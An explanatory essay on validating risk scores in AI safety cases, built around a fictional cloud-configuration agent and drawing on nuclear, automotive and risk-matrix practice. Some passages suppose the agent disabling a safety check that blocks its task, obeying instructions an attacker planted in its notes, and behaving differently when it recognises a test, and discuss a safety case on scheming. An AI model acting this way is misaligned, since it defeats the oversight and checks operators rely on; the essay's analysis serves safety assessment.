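# Validation of numerical risk scores in AI safety cases for novel systems

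## Safety cases, risk scores and what validating a score means

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have taken up the idea since 2024. Many safety cases rely on a risk score, a number or ranked level for how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. Validating a score means checking that it describes the real risk, not only that it was calculated correctly. When a system has a long history, engineers can do much of this by comparing the score with past failures. A novel system has no relevant failure record, so its score needs other evidence.

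In a fictional example, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) changes the settings of a large company's cloud servers. It controls how many machines run, which network connections stay open and which software version each machine uses. Its developer writes a safety case whose top-level claim is that the chance of the agent causing an outage costing over $1 billion is less than 1 in 10,000 per year. All figures in the example are illustrative.

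### Claims, arguments and evidence

The developer's top claim rests on three smaller ones: that the agent rarely makes a harmful change across the whole company, that automatic checks stop most of the harmful changes it does make, and that engineers can undo the rest before losses mount. Test logs and recovery drills are the evidence. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the most capable general-purpose systems, adds an objective (what counts as safe enough) and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

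Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI safety case whose objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of capability tests, expert advice on where the danger thresholds lie, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. None of these is a probability, so someone has to get from "the model failed these tests" to "less than one in ten million a year". Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that its evidence would suffice.

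### From Windscale to AI training runs

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates them to 1965 and describes them as a response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had relied on compliance with rules. Under the new approach, they set goals, and the operator, who knows the plant best, had to argue that the plant met them. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

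Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is uncertain. The review into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that industries adopt them on face validity rather than conclusive evidence that they help. Including a risk score in a safety case therefore doesn't in itself make the score more credible.

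The AI field adopted safety cases late. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts this history and argues that part of the method was lost in the move to AI. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous, whereas the maker of an aircraft engine argues from design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one part of the case.

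OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly answers that complaint. The company now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a second team member must write a dissent report on holes in the argument, with an independent view of the risk. Any senior reviewer can veto the run.

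### Hazard, harm, risk and threshold

Harm is injury to people or damage to things they value. In the standard vocabulary that Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity. In the cloud example, the hazard is the agent's power to change every server at once. A hazardous event might be a change that cuts off the machines that check passwords, and the harm would be the business lost while nobody can log in. A large hazard can carry a small risk if hazardous events are rare enough.

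A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a system may not be used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two limits like the nuclear ones, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

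Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers usually use capability thresholds as their criteria, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. An ability is easier to test than a risk, but a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would misuse the system or how well society could respond. Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates were still too unreliable to settle a decision.

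They also saw a problem with incentives. A threshold set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. A developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an honest estimate of 1 in 8,000 will be tempted to adjust small assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit.

### Four kinds of score

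The simplest score is a ranked level, such as low, medium or high, or a numbered class. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) "is low". Traditional engineering also uses ranks, such as safety integrity levels, which set how much risk reduction a safety function must achieve. Ranks put risks in order but don't measure how much they differ, so nobody can tell from the labels whether two medium risks add up to a high one.

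A likelihood band is a range of probabilities, often a factor of ten wide. For the cloud agent, it might run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer bands for advanced AI because rare or unprecedented events provide too little data for a precise figure. That seems right, but a band allows only for uncertainty within its range. An assessor who has overlooked a way the system could fail can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

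A single figure may be a probability or a frequency. A probability lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a stated period; a frequency is an expected number of events per unit of time or use. For rare events the two are nearly equal. If outages arrive independently at a constant rate of 0.0001 a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.0001), or 0.000099995. The choice of unit matters far more than the choice between probability and frequency. If the agent made 100,000 changes a year, the developer's claim would allow fewer than one billion-dollar outage per billion changes, which sounds very safe. But if 1,000 companies each ran the agent at the claimed limit, there would be one such outage among them every ten years on average.

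Expected loss multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the products. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing exactly $1 billion gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. So does a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1 million, although a large company could easily absorb that loss. The developer's claim does not cap the expected loss at $100,000, because "over $1 billion" includes $20 billion and the claim leaves out every smaller outage. The measure stops working for the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The expected loss would then be infinite too.

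### Clear, supported and right

Words are harder to compare and add than numbers, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Part of the problem is that "is this a good score?" combines three different questions.

One question is whether the score has a fixed meaning. Two readers of "1 in 10,000 per year" should understand it the same way, so the developer has to settle whether the $1 billion includes customers' losses and whether the figure describes the agent with or without its safeguards. The developer must also decide whether the figure covers every outage the agent causes or only the risk added beyond what human engineers would have caused. AI developers often report added risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they measure it against quite different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model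 and competitors' models. With ranked levels, canonical examples (agreed reference cases for each level) can fix much of the meaning.

A score can be clear but unsupported. How well it is supported depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, and it is distinct from any probability stated in the claim. For example, an engineer can be 60% confident that the yearly chance of an outage is below 1 in 10,000.

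The score is right if it matches the true risk, even if it was a guess. A careful estimate can still be wrong because of a fact nobody knew. It is also hard to check the score by watching the system. If the true yearly chance of a billion-dollar outage were 1 in 100, a hundred times the developer's limit, the company would still have a 99% chance of going the first year without one.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper on the reliability of computer simulations, verification concerns the relation between a model's specification and the software, and validation concerns the relation between the computation and the empirical world. For a risk score, verification means checking that the score was calculated correctly.

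Suppose the developer calculated its figure by multiplying three probabilities: a 1 in 20 chance per year that the agent makes a harmful company-wide change, a 1 in 100 chance that the automatic checks miss it, and a 1 in 10 chance that engineers then fail to undo it in time. The product is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, and a reviewer can check the multiplication in seconds. But suppose the tool for undoing changes runs on the same servers that the bad change takes down. The last probability is then close to 1, so the risk is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, even though the developer's arithmetic was correct.

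Ziosi and colleagues note that international guidance on risk assessment calls for independent reviewers to verify and validate an analysis, and for predicted outcomes to be compared later with actual ones. A reviewer who asked where the undo tool runs could have caught the mistake before any outage. The later comparison is not yet possible for a novel system because it has no outcomes to compare.

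### Three kinds of novelty

How much evidence is missing depends on what is new. Some systems are new designs with familiar hazards. Human mistakes and badly written scripts produced faulty settings that took servers down long before AI agents existed. If the cloud agent fails only in those ways, the company's outage records give the developer a starting rate and some idea of the cost. The developer still has to find out whether the agent makes such mistakes more or less often than people do.

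A new type of failure is harder to deal with. The agent might switch off a safety check that blocks its task, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in its stored notes. The result is still an outage, so the cost records remain useful, but the old failure rates do not cover outages caused in these ways. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers cannot simply calculate a new rate from the system's parts, as they can for a power grid by combining the failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network cannot be divided into components like that, and the system may discover ways to fail that its designers did not anticipate. If the agent switches off the automatic checks, their 1 in 100 miss rate also no longer applies, however many tests it was based on.

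Finally, the harm itself may never have occurred. Ziosi and colleagues give loss of control over AI systems as an example of a risk with no relevant historical data. The developer then has no record of frequency or severity, and the list of ways the harm could happen may be incomplete. For risks that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk, but its size must also be judged without data. The cloud agent's risk belongs mainly to the first two kinds. Outages are well understood, but those costing one company over $1 billion are rare, so there are few records of severity in the range the claim covers.

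## Fixing the meaning of a score with canonical examples

One assessor may use "severe" for an outage that disrupts work for an afternoon, and another for one that bankrupts the company. A canonical example ties the word to a case they both know. If they agree to call the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 severe, they can judge whether another outage would be better or worse. They still need written criteria, because the example alone doesn't show which feature counts: the number of computers that crashed, the days of repair work or the money lost.

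### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) uses well-known accidents to illustrate its levels. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency in 1990 developed it so that officials could explain to the public how serious a radiation event was. It has seven levels, and severity rises about tenfold from each level to the next. In effect, the designers started from the worst case and worked downwards, since a key aim, according to IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), was to keep lesser events clearly apart from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which is at Level 7. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is at Level 5, and an event that causes a single death from radiation is at Level 4.

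For large releases, assessors convert the radioactive material into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, in terabecquerels (trillions of atomic decays per second). Level 5 starts at about 500 terabecquerels, Level 6 at about 5,000 and Level 7 at about 50,000. The manual includes a worked example of a reactor fire, recognisably the one at Windscale, that released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. Each terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, so the total is equivalent to 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels. That whole range falls within Level 5, so the rating is clear even though the estimate is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

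IAEA chose the amount of radioactive material released as a measure, rather than the radiation doses people received, because a quick evacuation can keep doses small after a very bad accident. A near miss, in which safety provisions fail but nobody is harmed, can still reach Level 3. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet of example events, lists a 1989 fire at the Vandellós nuclear plant in Spain at that level because the fire disabled safety systems. The leaflet gives "no example available" for Level 3 harm to people at nuclear facilities. Level 3 still has a meaning there because written criteria define it, for instance as a non-fatal radiation burn.

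### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

INES rates events that have already happened, although the rating of a near miss at a working reactor depends partly on how likely the weakened safety provisions were to be needed. Car engineers have to rate failures in advance, and they use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets out the classes in the standard's 2011 edition.

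Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure describes how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. For most drivers, an E1 situation arises less than once a year and an E2 situation a few times a year. E3 means once a month or more for an average driver, and E4 means almost every drive. Controllability depends on how many drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm: at least 99% for C1, at least 90% for C2 and fewer than 90% for C3. The standard's annex gives examples of the classes, such as a sudden increase in radio volume for C0 (controllable in general) and brake failure for C3.

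A table converts each combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or into QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how much effort engineers must put into preventing the electronics from failing, and level D has the strictest requirements for development and testing. None of the ratings is the probability that the electronics will fail.

Khastgir and colleagues applied these classes to a driverless pod with no steering wheel or pedals. The controllability scale fits this vehicle poorly because it assumes a driver who can step in. A new design can therefore make an anchored scale harder to apply even when the harm, here a collision with a pedestrian, is familiar.

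### Severity levels and likelihood bands for AI

For AI systems, Wisakanto and colleagues offer six harm severity levels (HSL), with reference examples at each.

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash; a $20 million theft |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash; a $500 million scam |
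| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War; a pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war; an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period |

The steps are much larger than tenfold, and they grow. Wisakanto and colleagues multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21, and rounded the results, so 21 became 20, 21 × 34 became 700, and 21 × 34 × 55 became 40,000. They made the steps grow to reflect how the effects of AI can cascade through society.

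The $40 billion at HSL-4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion. The table equates each death with $10 million at HSL-1, 2, 3 and 5, and at that rate the 40,000 deaths at HSL-4 come to $400 billion. The examples also help to check the criteria. Hurricane Katrina, listed at HSL-3, caused about $125 billion of damage, which would put it at HSL-4 if that level started at $40 billion.

Most likelihood levels (LL) span a factor of ten. LL-8 covers chances from 1 in 10 to certainty, such as the chance of rolling a six with one die. LL-4 runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its examples include the chance that a random person has albinism. LL-2 runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, and the chance of getting 20 heads in a row is near the top of that range.

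Some of these examples are in the wrong band, so a reference table needs checking like any other calculation. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, but the table lists it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Four of a kind in poker (about 1 in 4,000) and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) have evidently been swapped. An assessor who used the dice example as a guide would overstate a risk by a factor of at least 46. The table also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so it has no level for a probability of one in a billion, the figure US aviation applies per flight-hour.

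### Placing the cloud agent's outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, whose flights took about five days to recover, put its loss at about $500 million.

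This incident is a good anchor for the cloud agent because it has a similar mechanism, in which one bad change reaches a great many machines before anyone can stop it. The severity is harder to match. The developer's claim concerns a loss of over $1 billion at one company, more than twice Delta's $500 million. HSL-2 on the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues runs from $200 million to $7 billion, so it can't distinguish either of these losses from the $5.4 billion lost across the largest companies in the United States.

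The anchor's level is also debatable. The CrowdStrike outage would move up to HSL-3 if companies outside the Fortune 500 lost another $1.6 billion in total, so anyone who uses it as a canonical example has to state whose losses count. The developer's "over $1 billion" also spans more than one level, because it covers everything from the middle of HSL-2 upwards. Giving one probability for losses between $1 billion and $7 billion and another for larger losses would be clearer.

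If the developer scores only the lower range, its calculated probability of 1 in 20,000 per year falls in LL-4. Wisakanto and colleagues assign Risk Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 9, to the combination of LL-4 and HSL-2. If the undo tool runs on the servers that the bad change takes down, the probability rises to about 1 in 2,000 per year and the risk rises to Level 3. The examples would be the same in both cases, so they would not have revealed the mistake.

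### Arithmetic on ranks

Assessors often combine ranks as though they were measurements. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a system could fail, rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. Suppose the cloud agent could erase customer records, which would be very serious but rare and easy to detect, with ratings of 9, 2 and 2. It could also slow down the company's website, which would be much less serious but a little more common and harder to notice, with ratings of 4, 3 and 3, and this failure would get the same priority number as the first, 36.

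A severity score of 9 isn't necessarily 2.25 times as bad as a 4. If each step up in rank meant a tenfold increase, the combined risks would be 10¹³ and 10¹⁰ in arbitrary units, and erasing the records would be 1,000 times worse. Other spacings would give different ratios. In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations AIAG and VDA replaced the priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

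Adding ranks can work better. The ISO 26262 table matches a sum of the class numbers: 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D and anything lower gives QM. Addition is reasonable if every step multiplies the risk by about the same factor, because the ranks then act as exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities. Controllability roughly fits this pattern, since the share of people who can't avoid the harm is at most 1% for C1 and at most 10% for C2. Severity has no such measure, so treating each severity step as equal to a step in exposure is in effect a value judgement about how many lesser injuries equal a death.

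### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

A risk matrix, such as the table of Risk Levels in Wisakanto and colleagues, has likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that companies and public bodies used risk matrices for everything from highway construction to terrorism, though little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He examined their mathematics and found several faults.

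One problem with risk matrices is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and it can give very different risks the same rating. In the AI table, a 2% chance of losing $10 million and a 90% chance of losing $190 million are both rated Risk Level 4, although the expected losses are $200,000 and $171 million.

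A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 2% chance of losing $200 million is rated Risk Level 5, one level above the 90% chance of losing $190 million, although its expected loss is only $4 million. Spending based on these levels would go to the wrong risk. Cox argued more generally that matrix categories should not be used to allocate resources. He also argued that the ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two users can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

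He shows that a risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose a matrix splits yearly probability at 50% and loss at $500 million, rating a risk low if both values are below these thresholds and medium if only one is. Suppose also that, for every risk the company faces, the probability and the loss in billions of dollars add up to 0.75. A 65% chance of losing $100 million is then rated medium, with an expected loss of $65 million, while a 40% chance of losing $350 million is rated low, with an expected loss of $140 million. Every low risk has an expected loss above $125 million and every medium risk has one below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings backwards.

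Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proofs, points out that ranking errors are possible even when probability and impact are independent and evenly spread. The negative relationship between the two is what allows a random ranking to do better than the matrix. This relationship is common because small losses usually happen more often than large ones. Whether the matrix reverses the order of two risks also depends on where they lie relative to its boundaries. If one risk is a million times larger than another, a sensible matrix will usually put them in the right order.

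Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them as a fast way to produce and present workshop results. That is a fair reason to use them for deciding which risks to examine first, but it doesn't help a developer who has to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000.

### Adding up low bands

Wisakanto and colleagues have a better reply to complaints about coarse scores, which is that wide bands avoid false precision. This is persuasive for a single scenario, but difficulties arise when a safety case covers many.

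Suppose the developer lists 200 separate ways the agent could cause a billion-dollar outage and puts each one in LL-4, which runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Adding the 200 probabilities gives a total between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. Even the lower total is 20 times the developer's limit, although each scenario looks acceptable alone. Simple addition slightly overstates the chance of at least one outage, but the error is tiny if the scenarios are independent (2% instead of 1.98% at the top of the range). The total could be much lower if many of the scenarios were the same fault under different names, but the developer would have to show that they were.

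Wisakanto and colleagues take the maximum risk level across scenarios, so that low risks don't dilute a high one, as they would in an average. But the maximum ignores how risks add up. In this example it stays at Risk Level 2, whereas the summed probability would give Level 4 or 5. An assessor can also lower the maximum by splitting scenarios. One scenario with a probability of 1 in 2,000 belongs in LL-5, but if the assessor divides it into ten with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each, all of them fall in LL-4 and the maximum drops by a level, even though the total risk is the same.

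The same framework produces a table that counts the scenarios in each cell, so a reader could add up the total. A developer making a claim about a risk threshold should do this addition themselves, using the low and high ends of each band to give the total as a range.

### Agreement between assessors

Anchored scales should at least help assessors agree. Khastgir and colleagues tested something close to this with 12 automotive safety specialists and engineers. Over four rounds, three groups of four rated two hazardous events involving the driverless pod, and some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. In the first round, ratings for the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist ranged from A to C. In the second round, two groups chose C and the other chose QM, three levels lower.

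Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability. For instance, severity was S2 if the pod was going over 16 km/h and the pedestrian under 2 km/h. The groups then gave three different levels for each event. They did not agree until the fourth round, and then on only one event, unintended braking, which they rated A. That agreement was partly luck, because one group had rated severity higher than the others and so must have rated exposure or controllability lower to reach the same result. The researchers gave no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but those ratings also differed.

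The experiment had only three groups and two events, too few to show how well anchored scales work in general, and it tested rules rather than examples. It does show that a table leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Khastgir and colleagues concluded that a rule-set must be exhaustive or very well explained.

Even if assessors agreed, their ratings could be wrong. They can share a mistaken belief, and a detailed scale may only help them express it consistently. An assessor can check a severity rating against an example by comparing the cloud outage with Delta's on how many systems stopped, for how long, and how many sales were lost. The dice example explains what a likelihood of 1 in 46,656 means, but it gives no evidence about whether the agent's outage is that unlikely.

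The CrowdStrike outage shows that one faulty update can stop millions of machines, but it doesn't provide a probability either. To calculate a failure rate, an assessor would need to know how many comparable updates went out safely. The assessor would also need to know whether the agent's changes were similar enough for that rate to apply. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors log such assumptions. Tests on cases with known answers can show whether a method tends to produce good estimates.

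### Choosing examples and going beyond them

Whoever chooses the examples can influence the score. If the developer uses Delta as its worst case, a billion-dollar loss at one company looks unprecedented. But the drug maker Merck put its losses from NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, at $1.4 billion. The developer could reasonably exclude NotPetya when estimating likelihood because it was an attack and not a faulty change. That is a weak reason to exclude it when estimating severity, since the company's computers are just as unavailable either way.

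Developers often have a motive to choose mild examples. Khastgir and colleagues report that car makers are always under pressure to reach lower integrity levels because higher ones make development more expensive. An AI developer that wants to release its product has a similar incentive. It would help if someone else chose the examples before the assessment starts and included near misses, which attract less publicity than disasters.

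Examples close to the boundary between two levels are especially useful. In one example from the INES manual, 15 members of the public each receive a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts, and the event is rated Level 3. If only one of them receives that dose and the other 14 receive between 1 and 10 millisieverts, it is rated Level 2. An assessor learns more about the boundary from this pair than from an extreme case such as Chernobyl. However, Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the examples and give less thought to harms unlike them.

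The top of a scale is the least reliable part. INES has nothing above Level 7, so Fukushima shares that level with Chernobyl although it released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. An accident ten times worse than Chernobyl would also be at Level 7. Wisakanto and colleagues extend their scale to events worse than the Second World War, but their examples at HSL-6 are imaginary. Assessors can use such examples to agree on what a level means, but not to check how much damage the event would do.

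The cloud agent raises the same problem at a smaller scale. A $20 billion loss is 40 times Delta's, but multiplying Delta's outage by 40 doesn't explain how such a loss could happen. Suppose the company has sales of $100 billion a year, or about $274 million a day, and counts every lost sale as a loss. A complete shutdown would cost $1 billion in under four days, but it would take 73 days to cost $20 billion. The developer has to ask what could keep the company offline for ten weeks. CrowdStrike's faulty file left the data on the crashed machines intact, so staff could restore the machines by deleting the file. An agent that can erase both the data and the backups could cause a different kind of damage, so that outage is not a useful guide to it.

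## Stating the assumptions a score depends on

The developer's figure for the cloud agent, a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar outage, is conditional on certain assumptions, such as that the company runs the version the developer tested. If the company installs a new version, the old figure may be much too low. Scores based on a long failure record also depend on assumptions, such as that the equipment and its use will stay much the same. But engineers with a long record will notice when failures become more common. With a novel system, they may not notice that an assumption has failed until the first disaster.

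### Five assumptions behind the cloud agent's score

For each assumption, the developer needs a reason to believe it, a way to notice if it fails and a rule for when to stop relying on it.

| Assumption | Justification | Monitoring | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version:** the company runs the version that the developer tested | Release records that match the installed model to the tested one | An automatic version check before each session | Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, until new tests are complete |
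| **Permissions:** the agent can change settings but cannot delete backups | Failed attempts by testers to delete backups from the agent's account | A daily comparison of the account with an approved list | Any new permission |
| **Tasks:** staff give the agent only the kinds of work that the tests covered | A comparison of the test tasks with a sample of real requests | A monthly count of requests unlike any test | More than a set share of unfamiliar requests, such as 2% |
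| **Independence of checks:** the automatic checks catch mistakes that the agent overlooks | A trial with harmful changes that the agent made in testing | Regular repeats of the trial on a copy of the network | A miss rate above 1 in 100, or a switch to a checker that uses the same model as the agent |
| **Honest test behaviour:** the agent acts in real use as it did in tests | Tests that closely imitate real work | A comparison of its error rates in tests and in use | Any sign that it behaves differently when it recognises a test |

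A simple program can monitor the version and the permissions, but checking independence takes more work. If the checker uses the same language model as the agent, it may miss the same mistakes. Suppose it misses half of the harmful changes instead of 1 in 100. The risk is then 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 400 per year, which is 25 times the developer's limit.

The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in deployment is the hardest to check. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August 2026 misalignment assessment that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Comparing error rates in tests and deployment would reveal a difference in everyday mistakes but not in the rare company-wide ones that matter here, because at a rate of 1 in 20 per year, the company would wait 20 years on average to see one.

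The table also leaves out the assumption that failed earlier in the example, that the undo tool would still work during an outage. The developer never wrote it down, so nobody checked it. Developers can find such gaps by asking what would have to be true for each number in the calculation to hold, or by bringing in outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on one published safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

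DeepMind assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers countered with two accidents that involved no stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage. The other was at the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss is less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm. Still, they had found an important assumption that rested mostly on an intuitive comparison with human employees.

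### Keeping a log

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record their assumptions in a Risk Assessment Entry Log, which is part of a spreadsheet tool. For each scenario, an assessor enters the steps that lead to the harm, the severity and likelihood levels, the key assumptions with a justification for each, the quality of the evidence, and any likely biases. The log also contains a description of the system, including its version, safeguards and intended uses. When the assessment is finished, the tool produces a timestamped copy as a permanent record, so the developer can't rewrite an assumption unnoticed after it proves wrong.

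The log also records how sensitive the result is to changes in critical assumptions. For the cloud agent, the entry might list a risk of 1 in 2,000 if the undo tool fails during an outage, 1 in 400 if the checks miss half of the harmful changes, and 1 in 40 if both happen. A reader can then see which assumptions would change the score most if they were wrong.

Logs can also help settle disagreements. If one assessor puts the outage in LL-4 and another in LL-5, the cause may be that only one of them expects the undo tool to work. In the procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors first make separate estimates, then compare their assumptions where the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree, but the framework uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

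This is a sensible design, although the tool was only in its first user tests when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Their list of required entries doesn't include the event that would make an assumption no longer valid. A developer would need to add that, because otherwise the log would record what people believed on the day of the assessment but not when they should stop believing it.

### When a score lapses

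Safety engineers limit a score's validity partly by naming the conditions in which it applies. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they argue for a system's safety only within an operational design domain, the environmental conditions the system was designed for. They also usually consider intended use but not attacks. The cloud agent's score might cover one model version, up to 20,000 servers and routine changes until the end of June. Outside those limits the score is unsupported, even if the risk has not changed. A cautious company would then have an engineer approve each change the agent proposes.

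Narrow limits make a score easier to defend, which gives a developer a reason to choose them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may pick a convenient context narrower than the one the system will work in. If the cloud agent's score leaves out attacks, another part of the safety case has to cover an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's notes.

The limits can also be too vague. DeepMind's safety case applied to "internal deployment", and its reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also asked what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. This mattered because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which make a product more useful. DeepMind could undermine the safety case just by improving the model as planned. The cloud agent's permissions are also likely to change,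 because a company that finds the agent useful will want to let it do more.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* limited its coverage by model version and set conditions that a later model had to meet to be covered. Claude Opus 4.1 met them. In February 2026 Anthropic added a limit by date, planning to reissue its risk report every three to six months. Regular reviews can catch gradual changes, but they help with an assumption that is already false only if someone rechecks it.

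### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a good list of assumptions leaves some chance that one of them is false or that the reasoning has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that chance in the score. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument behind the score is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

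P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the yearly risk of a billion-dollar outage is 1 in 10,000 if the developer's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. The second figure would be right if, for example, the checks missed 1 in 5 harmful changes and the undo tool never worked, since 1/20 × 1/5 × 1 = 1/100. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound. The calculation is then

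P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000. Most of the risk (84%) comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Better results under the same assumptions would therefore change little. If the developer somehow showed that the risk was zero when the argument was sound, the total would still be 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Starting from the developer's calculated figure of 1 in 20,000, the chance of a flawed argument would have to be below about 0.5% to meet the limit.

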